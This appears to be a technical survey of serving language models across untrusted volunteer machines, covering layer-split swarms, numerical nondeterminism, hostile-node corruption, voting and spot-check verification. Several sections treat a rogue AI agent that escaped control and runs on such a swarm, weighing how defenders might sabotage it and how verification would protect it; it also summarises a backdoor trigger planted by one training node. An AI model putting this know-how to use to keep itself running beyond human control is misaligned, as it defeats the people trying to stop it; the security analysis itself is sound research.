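# Untrusted nodes in decentralized language model serving: verification, and whether defenders could sabotage a rogue agent's network

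## How a language model runs on machines that do not trust each other

Decentralized language model serving means running a large language model on computers that belong to many different owners and exchange data over the ordinary internet. A large language model takes a text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, hundreds of billions of them in the larger models. Companies mostly keep the weights in their own data centres and sell access to the model. Some developers publish theirs, and then the main obstacle to running the model elsewhere is memory. Few people own a machine that can hold such a model, but a group of people may well have enough memory between them.

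When machines with different owners serve a model together, each machine is called a node and the group is called a swarm. Any node can return wrong numbers, and the client (whoever sends the request and uses the answer) often cannot tell. Most research treats this as a danger to the client. If an AI agent escaped control and ran itself on a swarm, people trying to stop it might also join the swarm and spoil its computation this way. How well either kind of interference works depends on what the machines send each other.

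### One request through a layer-split swarm

Most later work starts from Petals, a system described in *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022). It was designed to run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on consumer graphics processors (GPUs). BLOOM takes up 352 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight. A cheap GPU of the time held 8 GB, so the model needed 44 of them, or 22 after the developers compressed each weight to 8 bits.

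A language model divides easily because it is a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. In Petals every node holds a stage, a run of consecutive layers. A client that wants to continue a text first looks in a shared directory where nodes announce their layers, measures how quickly the nearby ones respond, and picks a chain that covers the whole model in the least time. It then converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers with the embedding table, which it keeps on its own machine. Call the result h_0. The client sends h_0 to the first node, and from there each node i applies its stage M_i to what the previous one produced:

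h_i = M_i(h_(i−1)), for i = 1, …, n.

These arrays are called activations. When the client receives h_n, it applies the output head, a final table that turns activations into a probability for every token. It then chooses a token, embeds it and sends the result through the chain again. The client holds only a small share of the model, under 3% of the weights for BLOOM (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*). The 2022 system generated about 0.8 tokens a second across 14 privately owned and university servers in Europe and North America.

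The formula leaves out memory of earlier text. In a step called attention, each layer computes a query for the token at position t and compares it with a key k_s for every position s up to t. The comparisons give weights a_(t,s), and the layer computes the sum over s of a_(t,s) · v_s, where v_s is a value belonging to position s. Keys and values at a position come from the activation at that position and don't change afterwards, so every node stores them in a cache for its own layers. M_i therefore depends on the node's cache as well as the incoming array.

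The work has two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt in one pass, which fills the cache on every node and produces the first new token. Decode then produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each decode step sends only the newest token's activation down the chain, about 24 KiB per hop for a model as wide as GPT-3.

An error during prefill persists through generation. If the third node returns a wrong activation for one token of the prompt, the fourth node computes keys and values from it and stores them, and the nodes after it do the same with what they receive. Attention reads those entries for every token the model goes on to generate, so the damage remains even if the third node makes no more errors. Petals' recovery procedure would not repair it. The client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage, and if a node drops out, it replays that copy to a replacement, which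 rebuilds the lost cache. Replaying a copy that contains the wrong activation would rebuild the same wrong cache.

The split between prefill and decode also makes the work faster to check. Decode is slow because the model generates tokens one at a time, but a verifier (a machine that checks another node's work) already has the finished text and can process all of it in a single prefill pass. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VeriLLM* that verification takes roughly 1% of the resources used for the original generation.

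Petals is now mainly of historical interest, but two newer systems use its chain of stages. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents one built for volunteer GPUs. The other, BloomBee, is designed for slow home connections (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*). A third successor is Mesh LLM, free software that McKelvey (2026, *Mesh LLM*) describes as pooling whatever GPUs people already own, privately or in a public mesh.

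Newer systems are faster, but the network still limits their speed. Chen and colleagues used Petals to run a 30-billion-weight model on three nodes in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, and compared it with the same arrangement inside a data centre. Network time per step rose from 10 milliseconds in the data centre to 58 across the three states, where it made up 57% of the total time. Any check that sends full activations to another machine uses more of the network, which is already the scarcest resource.

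### Whole models on single nodes, and what the client can inspect

In a simpler layout, each node holds a complete model, takes a prompt and returns text. *PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses this layout for a network of idle servers contributed by universities and small organisations. WWW.Serve (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an open market in which anonymous providers choose their own models and software. According to Block's *Mesh LLM* documentation, the software runs a model on one machine if it fits and splits it only if it doesn't. Layer-splitting is therefore necessary only for models too large for any one participant's hardware.

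The two layouts expose very different data. A Petals client receives the output of every stage, so it has each node's input and output, and anyone who also has the weights of one stage can recompute that stage alone. The client usually lacks those weights, which is why it joined the swarm, and it can't tell whether an activation is correct by looking at it. In the 2023 version, nodes send their output to the client and the next node at the same time, and the two recipients can compare checksums. This catches a node that sends them different arrays, but not one that sends the same wrong array to both.

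When each node runs the whole model, the client receives text, and it can judge whether the text makes sense or compare it with a second node's answer. WWW.Serve does something similar. It sends a small fraction of requests to two providers, has other nodes pick the better response, and moves credit from the loser to the winner. This measures quality, so a fluent answer with one altered figure might still do well.

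When one node runs the whole model, a wrong answer can be traced to that node. In a chain, an error in the final array could have come from any node. If each node is bad with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n nodes contains at least one bad node with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 2%, this is 36% for the 22-node version of BLOOM and 59% for the 44-node version, compared with 2% for a single node with the whole model. Parallax and BloomBee are both designed to use as few stages as possible for speed, and the shorter chains are also less likely to contain a bad node.

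How much a client can inspect depends on the software as well as the layout. In Mesh LLM's split mode, activations pass directly from node to node, while the client program sends its request to an address on its own computer and gets text back. Inspection is possible in a layer-split swarm only if someone has arranged to keep the activations.

Borzunov and colleagues warned that nodes holding the first layers can recover the client's input tokens from the activations they receive. They advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust.

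### Why honest machines disagree

It would be convenient if two correct computations always gave identical numbers, since a verifier could then recompute a stage and treat any mismatch as proof of a fault. They do not. Computers store fractional numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round after each operation, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example with three numbers:

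(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is so small compared with 10^20 that rounding removes it. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The effect also occurs with ordinary numbers, on a smaller scale. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders, using the 16-bit format that many models use, and the results differed in the last binary digit.

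A single layer involves many long sums, and a GPU splits each one among its cores. The order of addition depends on the kernel, the small program that performs one operation on the GPU. Chance matters less here than people often suppose. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU and got the same bits every time. But how a kernel sums also depends on how many requests it handles at once, so a client's numbers can shift slightly with how busy the server is.

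Different hardware is another source of disagreement. Software libraries pick different kernels for different GPUs, and the circuits that multiply matrices follow undocumented rules that change from one generation to the next. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven 32-bit matrix multiplications with Nvidia's standard library, using identical inputs on three of its GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. None of the seven gave identical results on all three GPUs. When two GPUs' results differed, between 88 and 99% of the output numbers were different, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

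Differences of this size can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Both runs always chose the most likely token, so the first produced "know" and the second "have". Each new token becomes part of the input, so the text that followed also differed. One small reasoning model's score on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and number of simultaneous requests.

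Because honest machines round differently, a check that requires identical text or identical bits would wrongly flag honest nodes. Practical checks must therefore accept some difference from the reference result, called a tolerance, and a hostile node can alter its results within that tolerance without failing the check.

One could instead try to remove the disagreement. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that fix the order of every sum, and these gave identical bits on all three GPUs, though only for the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) and not for attention or the smaller operations around it. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a verifier can re-run the model once and check for exact equality if the model, software and device are all fixed, but that real deployments mix GPU types and custom kernels. An open swarm is about the worst case of such mixing. Mesh LLM runs on Nvidia, AMD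 and Apple hardware and on ordinary CPUs, and Wang, Xia and colleagues consider it unrealistic to impose fixed software and hardware on independent providers. Identical arithmetic looks achievable for nodes that agree to buy the same GPU, but a swarm of strangers will probably continue to need tolerances for numerical differences.

### Faulty, cost-cutting and hostile nodes

*An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, assumes that nodes "may be faulty, rational, or malicious". All three kinds of node can produce similar wrong numbers, but stopping them takes different remedies.

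A faulty node returns wrong results by accident, for example because its memory is failing or its copy of the weights is outdated. It does not hide its errors or return better results when it is being checked, so almost any regular check will eventually find it.

The operator of a cost-cutting node (the draft calls such a node "rational") wants payment for work the node has not done in full. Fang and colleagues give the example of a node that promises a model with 8 billion weights and runs one with 1.5 billion. In VeriLLM, Wang and colleagues list less obvious ways to save, such as lower numerical precision, a compressed cache or pruned weights. The operator may well try to recognise test requests and process those properly. But the operator will not lose money on purpose, so a penalty should deter cheating if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the saving. For this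 reason, Petals' developers proposed that nodes put down deposits, which they would forfeit if caught cheating.

The operator of a hostile node wants the client to receive wrong results. The node can run the full model, answer correctly for weeks, and then change one activation in a chosen request. The threat of losing a deposit won't deter an operator who values the damage more. Several of the formal guarantees in the literature concern operators who cheat to cut costs. The proof in VeriLLM covers "rational adversaries", and the one in WWW.Serve covers providers who compete for credit. We can infer little from either proof about an attacker who is willing to lose the money.

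### When the client is a rogue agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools that let it act on other computers. A rogue agent runs and copies itself outside anyone's authorised control. Like any other client, it needs hardware for its model, and it would have to rent machines, borrow them from volunteers, or hijack them. Together these machines form a rogue swarm. If the model is too large for any one machine, the agent has to split it into stages across several, and it then depends on every node to compute its stage correctly.

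That puts the agent in the position of the Petals client. Nothing in the request path depends on who the client is or what it wants, and some designs deliberately hide the client's identity. PlanetServe, for example, sends each prompt in fragments through other users' machines so that the node that answers cannot link it to a sender. A check that lets a university reject a corrupted activation would also let a rogue agent reject one. If defenders found a way to corrupt a rogue swarm without detection, a criminal could use it against the university.

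The match is imperfect. A company can sue a provider that cheats it, and a rogue agent presumably cannot, although a blockchain program can hold deposits and confiscate them automatically without a court. An agent that has hijacked its nodes may also control their software more tightly than any volunteer network could. That would make it easier to require identical kernels, which allow stricter checks.

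## What a hostile node can do to the result

The operator of a hostile node can keep the client from getting an answer or make the answer wrong. The corruptions below are listed roughly from the easiest for the client to notice to the hardest, because a client who sees nothing odd has no reason to check anything.

### What the client sees

**A hostile node can reply late or not at all.** Every new token has to pass through every stage, so one slow node holds up the whole chain. If it adds a second per token, a 500-token answer takes more than eight minutes longer. The text that does arrive is still correct. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) describes a design in which nodes can crash and come back later. A crashed node loses its cache, so the prefill has to be repeated, but the result stays the same. That guarantee doesn't cover nodes that send wrong numbers.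 Deliberate delay looks the same as a bad home connection, but the client can replace a node that stops replying without knowing why it stopped.

If a node sends zeros or random numbers instead of its activations, the later stages receive no information about the prompt, and the text will usually be nonsense. A person reading it will notice at once, but a program that passes the answer straight to another program might not.

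**Stale activations.** A node can also send an array it computed earlier for a different input. VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, lists this among the ways a node can avoid work, along with making up activations and stopping early. A stale array is harder to spot than random numbers because it has the statistics of a real activation. The later stages may well turn it into fluent text that answers a different question.

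**A node can run a cheaper model than the one it promised.** Its answers will be on topic and competent, but somewhat worse than they should be. A client can't detect this from one answer, because good models make mistakes too. Suppose the promised model gets 90% of test questions right and the substitute gets 80%. A client needs about 130 questions to tell them apart with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest node and at most a 5% chance of missing a dishonest one. In a chain, a node can do the same on a smaller scale by compressing its own layers more than agreed.

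**Deliberate bias.** Borzunov and colleagues warn that people might join Petals to influence other users' outputs. This is easy for someone whose node holds the whole model, because they can run an altered model or simply edit the text. The operator of one stage in a chain has less control, since other people's layers process the array before it becomes text.

Some evidence suggests that a hostile node needs to control only a single stage to corrupt the result. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* describes an experiment in which one node in a training pipeline planted a hidden trigger word in the model. With the trigger present, the share of aligned responses fell from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the attack still worked in 60% of cases. Because the attack altered the weights, its effect can last after the node leaves, whereas a node that only serves a model has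 to interfere with each request. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that one serving node can ruin answers with changes no larger than the rounding differences that honest nodes produce.

A biased answer is the worst of these outcomes for the client because it can be fluent and almost entirely correct, with errors only where the operator wants them.

### Why honest nodes pass errors on

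One might hope that the honest nodes further down a chain would notice or correct a bad array. Suppose node i should send h_i but sends h_i + e_i, where e_i is the error. The next node applies its own layers properly to what it received, so the error in its output is

e_(i+1) = M_(i+1)(h_i + e_i) − M_(i+1)(h_i).

The node after that does the same with e_(i+1), and so on to the end of the chain. Layers in a language model normally add their result to their input instead of replacing it, so the original error stays in the sum unless a later layer happens to cancel it. The error also changes the later layers' own results, which are computed from that input.

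The error can therefore grow from stage to stage. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL*, a study of training on untrusted machines, that the error may stay below a detection threshold for several stages and cross it only later, setting off the alarm at an honest node.

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that an honest node can't refuse a suspicious input. In their example, a stage receives an array of zeros and cannot tell whether someone has tampered with it. The example seems too strong, since software could easily reject an array of zeros.

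The argument holds better for subtler changes, because each stage in a single chain produces only one array per input, so the next node has nothing to compare it with. Lu and colleagues contrast this with federated learning, in which every participant trains a full copy of a model and sends updates to a central server, which can compare them and discard the outliers.

Errors also spread through the text. If a bad activation makes the client pick a wrong token, that token goes back to the first node and becomes part of the input for every stage, so even the nodes ahead of the hostile one work on the wrong text. The later nodes also keep the bad entries in their caches, as in the prefill case described earlier.

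### How exposed a chain is

Since one hostile node can spoil the output, the client's risk depends on the chance of picking at least one. The earlier formula for a chain with a bad node gives this chance. Let f be the share of hostile nodes among those that hold each stage, and suppose the client picks a node at random for each of K stages. All K picks are honest with probability (1 − f)^K, so the exposure is

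P = 1 − (1 − f)^K.

With f = 5%, P is 18.5% for 4 stages and 67.6% for the 22 nodes that Petals' developers calculated for BLOOM. Keeping P below 10% requires a hostile share under 2.6% with 4 stages and under 0.5% with 22. When K·f is small, P is close to K·f, so halving the number of stages nearly halves P.

Exposure is an upper limit on damage, because a hostile node doesn't have to interfere with every request. If hostile nodes corrupt a random tenth of the requests they handle, the chance that a request through 22 nodes is corrupted drops to about 10%. But clients rarely send only one request. An AI agent that makes ten calls, each through four newly chosen nodes, has an 87% chance of using a hostile node at least once.

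The share of hostile nodes in the whole swarm can also mislead. If the share differs from stage to stage, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2)…(1 − f_K),

and for a given average share, P is lowest when the hostile nodes are spread evenly. At the other extreme, if every node that holds one particular stage is hostile, every request passes through a hostile node, however honest the rest of the swarm is.

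Petals clients look for the fastest chain rather than choosing nodes at random, so the risk depends on the share of traffic that hostile nodes attract. If hostile nodes make up 5% of the network but are fast enough to be chosen 15% of the time at each stage, the chance that a 22-node chain includes at least one of them is 97%, up from 67.6% under random choice. If they are slow and are chosen only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 20%.

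Choosing nodes by speed also makes a client's requests less independent, because the client tends to get the same few nearby machines each time. One client may use a hostile node for almost every request while a client in another city never does, so the average exposure across the swarm is a poor estimate for either.

### What sabotage did to a training run

*Integrity of peer-to-peer distributed LLM inference under malicious nodes*, by Cihangiroglu and Nocera (2026), addresses layer-split serving directly. Shi and colleagues group it with methods that compare activations with reference values. SENTINEL has detailed figures for cruder corruption, but they come from training rather than serving.

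Training sends activations forward through the stages, as serving does, and then sends gradients, the signals for adjusting the weights, backward. In their main experiment, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 nodes. They split the model into 16 stages, with eight nodes holding copies of each. Two of the eight nodes at each stage were hostile, but only a quarter of the hostile nodes were active at a time.

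Trusted machines called verifiers sat between the stages and inspected everything that passed. For each stage, they kept a running average m of the activations, updated at step t by

m_t = 0.9 · m_(t−1) + 0.1 · (average over the stage's nodes at step t).

They measured how far each node's array was from this average in four ways, and flagged the node if any distance fell outside the usual range for honest work. A node was banned after five flags, or immediately for an extreme deviation. It could clear old flags with 100 clean steps.

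The results below are for corrupted activations. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. Training without any attack ended with a loss of 3.82.

| What hostile nodes sent | Loss without checks | Loss with SENTINEL | Hostile nodes caught | Average steps to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% | 6.5 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 3.83 | 100% | 6.5 |
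| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% | 13 |
| 30% of signs flipped | 4.57 | 3.84 | 100% | 71 |
| Correct values plus random noise | 3.89 | 3.83 | 92% | 15 |

A loss of 11.76 is what a model would get by guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, so the zeros destroyed the training completely. Stale activations did nearly as much harm as random ones. Active hostile nodes made up only about 6% of an affected stage at any one time, but each batch of data had to cross many stages, so by the exposure formula more than half of the batches would have passed through at least one.

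SENTINEL detected hostile nodes well but also banned some honest ones. In the test with stale activations, one in nine of the banned nodes was honest. SENTINEL did worse in a harder test on a model with about 4 billion weights, where it caught 69% of the hostile nodes. The final loss in that test was 3.71, against 3.67 without an attack.

The fixed ratio of two hostile nodes in eight helped SENTINEL, which assumes that fewer than half of the nodes at every stage are hostile. If a quarter of 128 nodes were hostile and assigned to stages at random, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least one of the 16 stages had four or more hostile nodes. They would still have to coordinate to exploit this, and in the experiments false alarms rose significantly only when more than 60% of the hostile nodes did.

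Much of this success depends on features of training that serving lacks. Training averages over thousands of steps, so a few bad steps before a node is banned hardly matter. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that corruption below the threshold can move the final model only a limited distance from where it would have ended up. A client who asks one question doesn't get this averaging, and banning the node six requests later doesn't help if the answer was wrong.

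Reference values are also harder to set in serving than in training. Training batches come from the same dataset, and eight nodes process comparable batches side by side. A serving swarm may handle a legal contract and then a piece of code, and the activations for the two can differ greatly even when every node is honest. When Shi and colleagues adapted SENTINEL to serving, it raised false alarms on 88% of honest runs with one model, 71% with another and 2% with a third. A better adaptation may exist, but on these figures operators would have to test the method on each model before deploying it.

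SENTINEL also needs trusted verifiers and a warm-up period with only honest nodes, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main experiment. A Petals client could act as the verifier, since it already receives every stage's output. But it would still need activations known to come from honest nodes, and a swarm of strangers has no period when every node is guaranteed to be honest.

### One malicious model among six

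When each node runs a whole model, a hostile node affects the client through the text it produces. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one malicious model joins a group. They started with five versions of a 7-billion-weight model, each specialised in a different area, and added a sixth that they had instructed, trained or otherwise altered to give wrong or unsafe answers. They tried eight ways of combining the models on ten tests covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions.

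The damage was greatest with routing, in which a program called a router picks one model to answer each question. That makes routing the closest match to a swarm of nodes that each run a whole model. In the worst cases, average scores fell by 22% with one router and 35% with the other. If a router chose among six models at random and the malicious one always failed, the expected loss would be about 17%.

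The second router's results on a mathematics test suggest why it could be worse than that. The router scored 0.738 with the five honest models. One kind of malicious model lowered the score to 0.260, while another left it unchanged. Presumably the router sent most of the mathematics questions to the first and few or none to the second. As with speed-based routing in a chain, the damage depends on how much traffic the hostile participant attracts.

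Groups that exchanged text did better. In debate, where models read each other's answers and revise their own, the worst average drop was about 5%. Unlike an honest stage in a chain, an honest model in a debate has its own answer to compare with a bad one. Some individual scores are hard to interpret, though. The mathematics score rose from 0.653 to 0.726 with one malicious model in the debate, so adding a sixth participant evidently does more than add bad advice.

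Averaging the models' token probabilities at each step caused no average loss in performance, because each model has only a small influence on the result. In a swarm, this would require every model to process every token and the nodes to exchange probabilities over the internet at each step. The models would also generally need the same vocabulary. A related method, which amplifies the difference between the best model's token scores and the worst model's, was less robust: one malicious model cut its mathematics score from 0.565 to 0.220. The last two methods merge the models' weights before use, which has no real equivalent when nodes serve their models separately.

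Yang and colleagues then added a supervisor, an outside model that scored the participants' first answers and disabled the worst performers. The supervisor restored, on average, about 95% of the original performance in the routing and text-exchange systems. For the first router, one malicious model had cut the mathematics score from 0.576 to 0.420, and a supervisor raised it to 0.607. A defence that had no supervisor and spread questions across the router's top two choices reached only 0.459.

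This is encouraging for clients facing models that are bad at everything, but a hostile node that answers well except on a few chosen subjects would probably also score well with the supervisor. One of the supervisors was a 7-billion-weight model, the same size as the models it judged, so a client able to run it could have run one of the honest models instead.

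## Checking by repetition: duplicate work, majority votes and spot checks

A client can also give several nodes the same work and compare their results. This requires enough honest nodes, but not a supervisor that is better than the nodes. Volunteer computing projects developed these methods around 2000, when they were sending scientific calculations to strangers' home computers.

### What volunteer computing projects do

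SETI@home, which started in 1999, used volunteers' computers to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. According to *SETI@home* (2025), some results were wrong because of overheated hardware or software bugs, and others because volunteers had hacked the program to get credit for work they hadn't done. In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, a platform that many such projects share. In BOINC's standard check, as *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes it, the server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If not, it keeps sending the job to one more computer until enough results match or it reaches a limit.

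Agreement has to allow for rounding. SETI@home accepted two frequencies if they were within 0.1 Hz of each other, and two power readings if they were within 1%. Such tolerances fail for programs that BOINC's *homogeneous redundancy* page calls "divergent", in which tiny numerical differences grow into large ones. For those, BOINC can compare results only between similar machines, such as those with the same operating system and processor maker. In *Validation problems (update)*, valterc (2014), an administrator of a BOINC project at the University of Trento, reports that correct results from Windows computers didn't match correct results from other machines, so the project stopped comparing the two groups with each other.

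Generated text can also diverge between nodes, as in the earlier example of a near-tie between two tokens. A verifier can avoid this by giving the finished text to a second node, so that both nodes process the same tokens, and then checking that their activations match within a tolerance.

Running every job twice cuts a project's capacity by at least half. To reduce this loss, BOINC counts how many results in a row from each machine have passed the comparison. Once the count is above a threshold, BOINC repeats only some of that machine's jobs, and the share it repeats falls towards zero as the count grows. In SETI@home this cut the loss from 50% of computing power to a few percent.

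*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposes a different approach for projects that pay their participants. The project works out a few answers in advance and hides these "ringers" among the participant's tasks. Someone who does a share x of the work finds all k ringers with probability x^k. With 20 ringers, a participant who skips a tenth of the work has a 12% chance of going undetected.

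Ringers suit searches in which all tasks look alike. They would protect a language model's clients less well, because a hostile node can process every test question correctly and corrupt only requests about, say, one company. Repeating a random sample of real requests avoids this weakness because any request might be in the sample.

### How often colluding nodes win a vote

Suppose a share f of the nodes available for a stage is hostile. The client picks 2m − 1 of them at random, gives them all the same input, and accepts the result that at least m of them return. In the worst case the hostile nodes collude and all send the same wrong result. They win the vote if they make up at least m of the picks, which has probability

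P_vote = Σ (from j = m to 2m − 1) of C(2m − 1, j) · f^j · (1 − f)^(2m − 1 − j),

where C(2m − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j nodes out of 2m − 1. For a vote of three this is 3f²(1 − f) + f³. With f = 10%, hostile nodes capture a vote of three 2.8% of the time and a vote of five 0.86% of the time.

A chain of K stages needs an honest majority at every stage, so the chance that hostile nodes capture at least one is 1 − (1 − P_vote)^K. The table gives this chance for f = 10%.

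| Nodes per stage | One stage | 4 stages | 22 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 10% | 34% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 11% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 3.4% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

A vote of three therefore helps substantially in a short chain, but over 22 stages the client still faces a close to 50% chance that at least one stage is captured. Even seven nodes per stage don't bring that risk below 5%.

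The client also has to hold the vote at every stage. If it ran the prompt through three separate 22-node chains and compared only the final outputs, each chain would have a 90% chance of containing at least one hostile node. The chance that at least two of the three chains were entirely honest would be only 2.7%.

BOINC adds a third machine only after two disagree, which gives the same 2.8% with fewer runs. If hostile nodes always cheat, two randomly chosen nodes disagree 18% of the time, so each stage takes 2.18 runs on average instead of 3. With a language model, though, the client would first have to rebuild the added node's cache, as Petals does when a node drops out.

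Voting at least doubles the computation, and it multiplies the network traffic because the client has to send each activation to every voter. The client also has to wait for a second matching reply before it can start the next stage. This delay matters more in chat, where the user waits for every token, than in BOINC, where jobs can wait days for a slow volunteer. Duplicate work could cost a rogue agent less than it would cost a university if the agent runs on hijacked machines, because it doesn't pay for the hardware or the electricity.

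Voting requires far more duplicate work when hostile nodes are common. Sarmenta (2002), in *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems*, proposed combining it with random checks. The combined method uses the votes and each worker's record in earlier checks to estimate the probability that a result is correct, and repeats the job only until that probability is high enough. A related paper, *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, tests the idea in a simulation with 200 workers. If a fifth of them are saboteurs, voting alone would need more than 32 times the original work to reduce the error rate to one in a million, while the combined method needs about three times.

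### What spot checks catch

In a spot check, a verifier repeats a random share s of a node's outputs. If the node corrupts a share c of its outputs, and the choice of what to check doesn't depend on what the node corrupts, then each output has a probability s·c of being both corrupt and checked. The chance of catching the node within n outputs is

P_caught = 1 − (1 − s·c)^n.

With s = 5%, c = 10% and n = 500, this is 92%.

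If the verifier regenerates the checked answers from scratch, the extra work is 5%. It can be far less if the verifier processes the finished text in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a training run that used text generated by untrusted nodes, reports that such audits are up to 100 times faster than generation. Operators don't know which of their nodes' outputs the verifier will choose, so an operator who wants to be paid has a reason to do all the work properly.

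A node can still do a lot of damage before a check catches it. Each corrupted output has a 5% chance of being checked, so the node corrupts 20 outputs on average, counting the one that exposes it. If it cheats less often, the average is still 20, spread over a longer period.

Sarmenta deals with this by discarding everything a caught worker has submitted and having others redo it. Corrupting more results therefore raises a saboteur's risk of losing them all. At a spot-check rate of s, a saboteur that corrupts a share c of its n results escapes all checks with probability about e^(−scn), so the expected share of its results that are wrong and survive is c·e^(−scn). This is highest at c = 1/(sn), where it equals 1/(s·n·e), with e ≈ 2.718. With a 5% spot-check rate and 500 results, the saboteur does best by corrupting 4% of its work, and the expected share of its results that are accepted errors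 is about 1.5%. If a tenth of the workers are saboteurs, about 0.16% of all accepted results are wrong.

That may be good enough for a scientific project that can hold back its results until a batch is complete, but a language model's client usually acts on an answer right away. Redoing the work would still show which old answers to distrust, if someone kept a record.

### Why one strike is hard to deter

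Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, calculate how often a paid network has to check. Let C be the cost of running the model, R the payment, S the penalty for a wrong result, and r the share of nodes that collude with the cheat. A cheat saves C, but if an honest node checks the result, which happens with probability p(1 − r), the cheat loses R + S. Honest work therefore pays better when

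p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

For example, if C = 1, R = 1.2, S = 100 and r = 10%, checking just over 1% of requests is enough. Golle and Stubblebine's *Distributed Computing with Payout* likewise assumes that participants are motivated by financial gain.

Hostile operators may gain something from the wrong answer itself. Call that gain D, and suppose optimistically that a checked answer does no harm. The condition becomes

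p > (C + D) / ((1 − r)(R + S + D)).

With the same numbers and D = 100, the network has to check 56% of requests. With D = 1,000, the formula gives more than 100%, so no rate of checking would deter the operator. A larger penalty would help, but only if honest participants were willing to deposit that much money too.

The detection formula leads to the same conclusion. If a node corrupts a single output, the chance of catching it is s, or 5% in the example, no matter how many honest outputs the node also produces. To catch that one corrupted output 90% of the time, the verifier would have to repeat 90% of the work. Golle told The New York Times that one talented or lucky hacker could ruin a distributed computation.

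Even when the check catches a single wrong output, the error may look like an accident. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) cites measurements by Kondo and colleagues in which 35% of volunteer machines returned at least one error. Banning every such machine could have reduced the project's throughput by up to 40%. An administrator who tolerates isolated errors to avoid this loss will also let some isolated sabotage go unpunished.

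Adaptive checking saved SETI@home a lot of computing power, but it makes it easier for a node to cheat after building a good record. A node that has passed many comparisons faces fewer of them, so an operator who knows the rule can wait until then to corrupt results. Silaghi and colleagues raise this objection to systems that rely on a worker's record. Keeping a minimum rate of random checks for trusted machines, as SETI@home did, limits how long such a node can go on corrupting results, but does little to prevent a single well-timed error.

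### Collusion, matching answers and new identities

The voting formula assumes that hostile nodes always vote together. Voting works much better if they cheat at random and independently, because two of them will rarely cheat on the same job. Silaghi and colleagues calculate the error rate for a vote of three in both cases, with 3.5% of workers hostile and each starting an attack on 3.35% of jobs. The rate is about 4 in a million for independent saboteurs and 240 in a million for colluding ones. The colluders cheat only when they already have a majority, so they never lose a vote and are harder to identify.

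Silaghi and colleagues propose collecting many votes before judging any worker. The server first looks for workers whose records fit random, independent cheating. It then reruns disputed jobs in which an apparently honest worker was outvoted. In simulations this worked well if most workers were honest, but the colluders didn't know about the method and so didn't try to evade it. A swarm could use something similar to remove bad nodes over time, but it is too slow for deciding which answer to give a waiting client.

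Comparing results only between similar machines can make collusion easier. Suppose hostile nodes are 10% of a swarm but 30% of the nodes with one type of GPU. They would hold a majority in 22% of three-node votes among those nodes, compared with 2.8% across the whole swarm. An attacker could gain this advantage by buying a GPU that few others in the swarm use. Similar machines may also share a bug that makes honest nodes agree on a wrong result.

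Matching answers can also be weak evidence that the work was done. Anderson notes that if a program nearly always gives the same answer, a cheater can return that answer without running the program. Many questions to a language model carry a similar risk, since a small model will often answer a factual question with the same word as a large one. Anderson suggests asking for extra output that depends on the intermediate results. For a language model, activations would be a much better check than the final text.

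Even scientific results that appear to match can differ. In *Results discrepancies*, a post on the forum of the particle physics project LHC@home, someone re-running old cases reports finding two results for the same case that differed slightly, though both had passed validation. The cause was unknown at the time of the post.

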